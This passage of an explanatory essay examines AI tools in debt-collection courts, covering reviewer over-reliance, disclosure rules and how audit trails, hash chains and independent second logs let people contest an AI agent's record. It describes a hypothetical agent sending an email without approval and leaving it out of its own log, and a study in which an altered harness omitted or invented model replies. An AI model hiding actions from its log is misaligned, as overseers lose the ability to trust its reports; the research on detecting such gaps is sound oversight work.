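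The unaided students caught most of the major defects with a checklist and just under six minutes a case, which may be the most interesting result for a court without an AI budget. If the court's attorneys spent that long on all 30,000 requests, they would need roughly 900 more hours a year, or about half of one full-time job. But wrongly rejecting 18% of valid requests would mean more than 5,000 false alarms a year. Experienced staff would probably make fewer, but the assistant seems most valuable for avoiding these errors.

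### Over-reliance and the simulated setting

A reviewer who trusts the assistant too much may accept a mistake that she would have caught alone. Worledge and colleagues found some overreliance of this kind across the requirements. Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they tended to do worse on the questions it got wrong than students who had never seen its advice. Over the whole trial, following good advice helped students more than following bad advice hurt them.

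Over-reliance could get worse in daily use. The students reviewed 12 cases in one session and knew they were in a study, while the court receives around 600 requests a week. After a month of seeing "Satisfied" on nearly every line, an employee has less reason to open the cited page. Even without software advising him, Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC skipped most of the text in his foreclosure affidavits.

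The assistant used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that several later generations have overtaken. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but that may not solve the problem, because people tend to check less when mistakes are rare. A court could test its staff by adding files with known defects and counting how many they catch.

The setting also differed from a real court. Court attorneys have much more experience than the students, so they might gain less from the assistant, but they also have less time and no standard checklist, so they might gain more. The students faced no consequences for rejecting a case, whereas a rejection at the court creates more work and may bring a complaint from the plaintiff. The team is planning a year-long study at the court, which should give better evidence of the assistant's effect there.

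To test for bias, they replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that suggested a different race or gender. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This does not rule out bias from other details, such as an address or a list of purchases.

### When the law changes

The assistant applies the requirements as the court understood them in September 2025. Several of the court's judges are now considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rule. If they decide, for example, that a debt buyer's employee cannot vouch for a bank's records, many of the declarations that passed the audit may fail.

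A judge can adopt that reading in one ruling, but somebody would then have to rewrite the assistant's instructions, check new sample files by hand and retest the assistant. Until then, staff would see "Satisfied" beside declarations that the judge no longer accepted. Worledge and colleagues kept the requirements separate in the software so that the court could change one without changing the others, but they acknowledge that the problem is unsolved.

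A software assistant that saves staff time could instead make a stricter reading practical. Judges may avoid one today because their staff have no time to apply it. Much depends on whether the court can change the software itself or has to ask an outside supplier.

### What litigants learn about the court's use of AI

Some California courts have also tested Learned Hand, a commercial AI tool that summarises filings and drafts legal analysis for judges. In a default case, usually only the plaintiff reads the ruling, and the plaintiff has no reason to complain about a defect the software missed.

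California's court rules on generative AI took effect in September 2025. A court that allows its staff to use the technology must have a policy requiring them to take reasonable steps to verify the output. The policy must also require disclosure, but only when the court gives the public material that consists entirely of AI output. A recommendation that a research attorney reads and approves internally would not have to be disclosed. A separate standard for judges deciding cases only advises them to consider disclosure.

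A defendant can therefore lose by default without learning that software read her file. Telling her would take the court very little effort, and the European payment order already includes a plain statement of how much the court has checked. Knowing this would help her most if she later asked the court to reopen the case, because she could then ask which pages the software had relied on.

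## Audit trails that let a person contest a machine's record, 2018 to 2026

A defendant who knows that software prepared or read a claim still needs an audit trail to find out where it went wrong. An audit trail is a record of the inputs, steps, versions and people behind a result that lets someone else reconstruct and check that result.

Suppose the debt buyer's AI agent prepared the claim against the woman with the old credit card. She would need seven kinds of information to test the claim. The table gives an invented log entry for each.

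| What she needs | Sample log entry |
|---|---|
| Source data | Row 4,182 of the bank's sale file: balance $2,600, last payment March 2022. Also opened: 30 statements, 2 call recordings |
| Transformations | Interest on $2,600 at 8% a year for 702 days: $400 |
| Software and model version | Claim program 3.2, with the exact version of the language model |
| Instructions | Template 14: draft a claim for the full balance plus interest |
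| Known faults | Program 3.2 skips letters stored as photographs. Reported 2 June, not fixed |
| Human approvals | 6 July 2026: employee 118 approved $3,000 nine seconds after opening the claim, without opening any statement |
| Later edits | 7 July 2026: employee 52 changed the last payment date from March 2022 to August 2022 |

A lawyer could use these seven lines to contest the claim. If the woman wrote to dispute the balance and the company stored her letter as a photograph, the agent never read it. In a state with a four-year limit on debt suits, a claim filed in July 2026 over a last payment in March 2022 is too late, and the edit of 7 July hides this. From the approval entry, the lawyer could also answer a question that Thomas Cox could settle in the GMAC case only by questioning Jeffrey Stephan under oath.

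The log would be less useful for contesting the bank's figure, because it would not show a payment that the bank had failed to credit. She could at least use it to work out which statements to ask for.

### Getting the records from the other side

A company has little reason to hand over such a log voluntarily, and a court might not order it to. Stephen Mason wrote on the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies blog in December 2020 that judges often refuse requests for disclosure about computer evidence. Courts tend to dismiss a broad request as a "fishing expedition" unless it identifies the issue it concerns. But a person who hasn't seen a system's error log can't name the fault she is looking for. The sub-postmasters faced this problem before the Post Office first disclosed Horizon's error records in 2018.

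A justice minister had asked the barrister Paul Marshall in August 2020 for ways to improve matters. The resulting paper, by Marshall, Christie and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, proposes disclosure in two stages. The first begins when a party challenges computer evidence on reasonable grounds. The other side must then disclose:

- known bugs and what it did about them, including error logs and records of software changes;
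- its security standards, including who can read or change the data;
- relevant audits of the system;
- evidence that it manages its error and change records reliably, with precautions such as digital signatures against corruption.

A person with suitable authority and knowledge must confirm that the company made a reasonable search and took reasonable steps to check that nobody could alter the data undetected. Anyone contesting the record does not have to say which fault they suspect.

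The second stage follows only if these documents give grounds for doubt. They might record many failures or a specific defect that could matter to the case, or the company might be unable to show that it controls its own systems and data. The company must then prove that none of these problems might have affected the evidence. In the sample log, the fault with photographed letters would probably be enough to trigger this stage, and the debt buyer would have to show that it had not missed a letter from this customer.

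The requirement about corruption comes partly from experience. Marshall and colleagues describe a case in Cardiff in which prosecutors accused nurses of wilful neglect because of a mistaken reading of corrupt patient data. Seventy-three nurses faced disciplinary proceedings.

The first stage should not cost much, because a professionally managed system keeps most of these documents anyway. For off-the-shelf software, the proposal calls only for the version number and the supplier's release notes for that version and later ones, which list errors since corrected. This would work less well for a language model, because release notes for a new model seldom identify which documents the old one misread. The debt buyer's own tests on sample files would be more useful to someone contesting the record.

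Marshall and colleagues propose that the judge consider how much doubt remains given the other evidence, even if a system has a good record. Their paper reportedly went to the Attorney General and the chair of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee. Six years later, the criminal rules do not appear to include such a procedure.

### How a hash chain works

Disclosure helps only if nobody rewrote the log first. Many designs guard against this with a hash chain. A hash, the digital fingerprint of a piece of data, is a short code that changes completely if anybody alters a single character. In a hash chain, each entry includes the code of the entry before it. With invented four-character codes (real ones are much longer), a chain of three entries works like this:

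1. Entry 1 reads "Bank balance $2,600". Its code is 7c1e.
2. Entry 2 reads "Interest $400; previous code 7c1e". Its code is b94a.
3. Entry 3 reads "Claim approved for $3,000; previous code b94a". Its code is 20d5.

Suppose an employee later changes the balance in entry 1 to $2,900. The code for entry 1 becomes e03b, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so anybody who recalculates the codes will notice the mismatch. Removing entry 2 or swapping two entries would also break the chain.

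A more careful employee would recalculate the later codes too. The new chain would be consistent, but it would end in a different code, say 91f7. Only somebody who had kept the original code, 20d5, could tell that the chain had been forged, so a company should regularly deposit its latest code with an outsider, such as a timestamping service. The outsider can't learn anything about the entries from the code.

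Now suppose that the agent opened the woman's letter between the first two entries and didn't record it. If nobody has altered the log since, every code is still correct, including the one the outsider holds. The codes would also be correct if the software had written a false entry in the first place. A hash chain can show that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them (integrity), but not that the log has an entry for everything that happened (completeness).

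### Why the log needs a second writer

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that an agent's log cannot, on its own, show that nothing was left out. For example, an agent might send two emails in a month, both with a person's approval. If it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log, the log would be identical, so nobody who read only the log could conclude that a person had approved every email. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the log would pass those checks in either case.

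A mail server run by someone else would have recorded the third email. If the record of approvals is complete, that one email would be enough to disprove the company's claim that a person approves everything. Proving the claim is much harder, because it requires an independent record that would have revealed any unapproved email.

Zhao therefore proposes that a company set four things before anyone examines its logs: the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A debt buyer's statement that it checks its claims is too vague to test, but it could state that, for every claim it filed in July 2026, an employee opened the latest bank statement before approving the amount. An auditor could then compare the court's list of claims with the list of opened documents from the company's file system. If the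 file system's records for one week were lost, the verdict for the affected claims would be "undecidable", since a missing record doesn't prove that nobody opened the statement.

Records of approval need particular care because the agent that needs the approval often keeps the record. In Zhao's worked example, the agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the confirmation doesn't count because the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. JustClaim's planned service for bulk claims, as described publicly, has a similar weakness because the claimant's own software supplies the details of the signature. A better approval record would come from a system outside the agent's control and specify the exact amount and documents, though it still could not establish what the person understood.

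Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (*Hearsay*, 2026) in which a hash chain flagged none of 28 false logs, while a log kept elsewhere exposed all 28. They used a coding agent called aider and altered its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and writes the log. In 14 runs the harness left the model's reply out of the log, and in the other 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain missed these changes because the harness calculated it from the false log.

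The second log came from a separate program that recorded everything passing between the harness and the model, along with the processes and file changes on the computer. The researchers compared the two logs. Anything only in the second log was an omission from the first, and anything only in the first was probably an invention.

This was the easiest of their tests, because they knew in advance which logs were false and how. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before running three agent programs with a different company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs under the exceptions they had named beforehand. Exceptions added later reduced the false alarms to one.

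Dai and colleagues also found omissions they had not planted. SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejected some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections, which left gaps in 19 of 28 logs. A judge would be unlikely to notice such gaps, even by reading carefully. The researchers asked people to look for small alterations in logs, with three readers for each, and a majority of the three spotted only 37% of the alterations. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

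All of this evidence comes from coding tasks of seven minutes or less. In a debt case, the right second record depends on what is in question. The company that supplies the model may keep its own copy of each exchange, and in one set of runs those copies exactly matched the researchers' second log for all 708 calls. The court's filing system can show what the debt buyer filed and when. But an outside log of the agent's work would only confirm that the agent copied $2,600 correctly from the row, not that she owed it.

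### Two designs for agent logs

Two experimental systems from 2026 try to turn agent logs into evidence that outsiders can use. The one by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, records eight things about each action:

1. what the model proposed to do;
2. which automatic rules checked the proposal;
3. whether a person approved it;
4. what actually ran;
5. what changed as a result;
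6. which documents the agent had used;
7. which software versions were running;
8. who delegated the task.

This covers most of the woman's list, but not known faults. The system links the entries in a hash chain, groups them into batches and publishes a short code for each batch on a public blockchain, so two companies in a dispute need not have agreed in advance on an outsider to hold the codes.

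The developers tested it mainly on artificial logs of 10,000 entries, which they altered at ten different positions. A plain hash chain caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed changes to the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against. The complete system caught them at all ten, and also detected attempts to show different versions of the log to different people. The developers say they do not promise a complete log, since an action that bypasses the recorder will not appear in it.

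*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) focuses more on reconstructing what happened. It packs a whole run into one file with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a signed statement that secrets such as passwords have been removed. An investigator can then replay the run using the model's stored replies. For the debt claim, the investigator could check whether those replies lead to a demand for $3,000, but not whether the model would give the same replies again.

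The replay feature is far from finished. In tests, it never had to call the live model, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end. The system rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried, and it recorded every expected call to the model and its connected tools. But the files were only about 65% complete when measured against everything the test scenarios should have produced. No independent party has yet tried to verify a file. A person who holds the signing key could also sign a false file, and later checks would not reveal it.

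Agent Flight Recorder seems better suited to disputes about whether someone changed the log, while NovaFabric seems better suited to disputes about how the agent reached its result. Neither would stop a company from leaving out an inconvenient letter. The published tests used prepared scenarios, so it is unclear how either would perform when one side has a reason to hide something.

### The EU's logging duties

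Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation if a decision based on such a system has legal effects on her or harms her in a similarly serious way. The organisation using the system must explain what part it played and the main elements of the decision, but does not have to give her the log.

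Six months is a short time to keep the log of a debt claim. If a European debtor first learned of an order when her employer withheld her wages, the log might no longer exist.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the logging and retention duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some uses in courts and public benefits. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anybody can use the right yet.

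These duties probably won't apply to a private creditor's filing tool. Annex III covers AI that helps a judicial authority interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude from this category tools that parties and their lawyers use, even to prepare court papers, but include a court's tool for drafting payment orders. If a lender used AI to request 50,000 payment orders and a court used AI to draft them, only the court's system would need a log under this heading. The guidelines are a draft, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively (DLA Piper, 2026).

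A creditor's software could still qualify under another heading in Annex III, AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness. That might cover a program that scores debtors on how likely they are to pay. Annex III also includes AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. In Europe, the Act would therefore cover a new version of Robodebt that used a language model, but probably not the original, because dividing a year's income by 26 is not artificial intelligence in the Act's sense.

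### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Keeping a log takes little time, storage or money. Agent Flight Recorder typically takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, and Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the codes for 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain. If a debt claim produced 50 entries, that would be about a tenth of a cent per claim. The second log in *Hearsay* took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, although the researchers calculated that 1.08 times would be enough.

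Retrieving and reading logs costs much more. Fujitsu charged the Post Office for Horizon's detailed transaction data, which may be one reason prosecutors often did not get it. An expert who spent two days on an agent's log could easily cost more than the $3,000 in dispute. A debt buyer should therefore have to produce a one-page summary like the sample log, with the full log available if something looks wrong.

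Trade secrets are a weaker objection here than they first appear. Most of what the woman needs concerns her own account, and a version number or a list of known faults reveals far less than source code. If somebody has to inspect the code, they can do it once for everybody, as independent firms did with New Jersey's breath-testing machine. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, the CJEU held that European data protection law entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If a company claims that this would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

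Privacy is a more serious concern, since a full log may contain recorded phone calls, addresses and bank details. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each entry with a separate key, so a company can disclose three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest. This works as long as the company cooperates, but if a court orders it to hand over the key for a whole batch, every entry in that batch becomes readable. Zhao suggests that the second record should contain only what an auditor needs to reach a verdict, and that access and retention should be limited. For debt claims, a sensible retention period might be as long as the creditor can still collect, because the debtor may need the log until then.

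### Checking a sample of cases

A defendant who never answers the lawsuit will not ask for a log, however good it is. A court or regulator could check a sample of these claims on her behalf.

Suppose a debt buyer files 30,000 claims in a year and 1% contain a serious error. If a court picks 100 at random, the chance that at least one contains such an error is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 claims, it is 95%. The sample size matters much more than the total, so a court could also use a sample of 300 for a company that files ten times as many claims. Reviewing 300 files would take about 70 hours at the 14.1 minutes per file that the Los Angeles auditors needed.

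A sample of 300 would often miss rare errors. If only one claim in a thousand is wrong, the sample has a 26% chance of including a wrong claim. A sample without errors also doesn't clear the company completely, because the error rate could still be almost 1%, or nearly 300 bad claims among the 30,000.

The records that checkers compare matter as much as the number of files they read. Todd Fabacher's spot checks at the Mel Harris law firm and the Los Angeles audit both used only the debt buyers' own data and papers. To find a wrong balance, the court would have to choose the claims itself, after the company filed them, and get the original lender's statements for each. That would take longer than 14 minutes, and some statements may no longer exist.

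An audit trail is most useful after a sample has revealed an error. If version 3.2 of a program missed one customer's letter, the debt buyer can search its logs for every other claim that version prepared, and the court can hold back those default judgments. Without version numbers in the log, the court would know only that one claim was wrong. New Jersey's calibration records similarly let the state trace suspect breath tests.

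Courts would need clear authority to do this, which the Michigan clerks lacked. A regulator such as the CFPB can already demand a company's files, but it acted against the largest debt buyers only after they had filed many lawsuits.

The penalty would also have to account for how few claims anyone checks. If a company expects to gain $66 from a bad claim and a court examines one claim in a hundred, the fine for each error found would have to be at least $6,600 to stop unchecked filing from being profitable on average. A court could avoid such large fines by refusing to grant any of the company's pending default judgments until the company had rechecked the claims against the lender's records.
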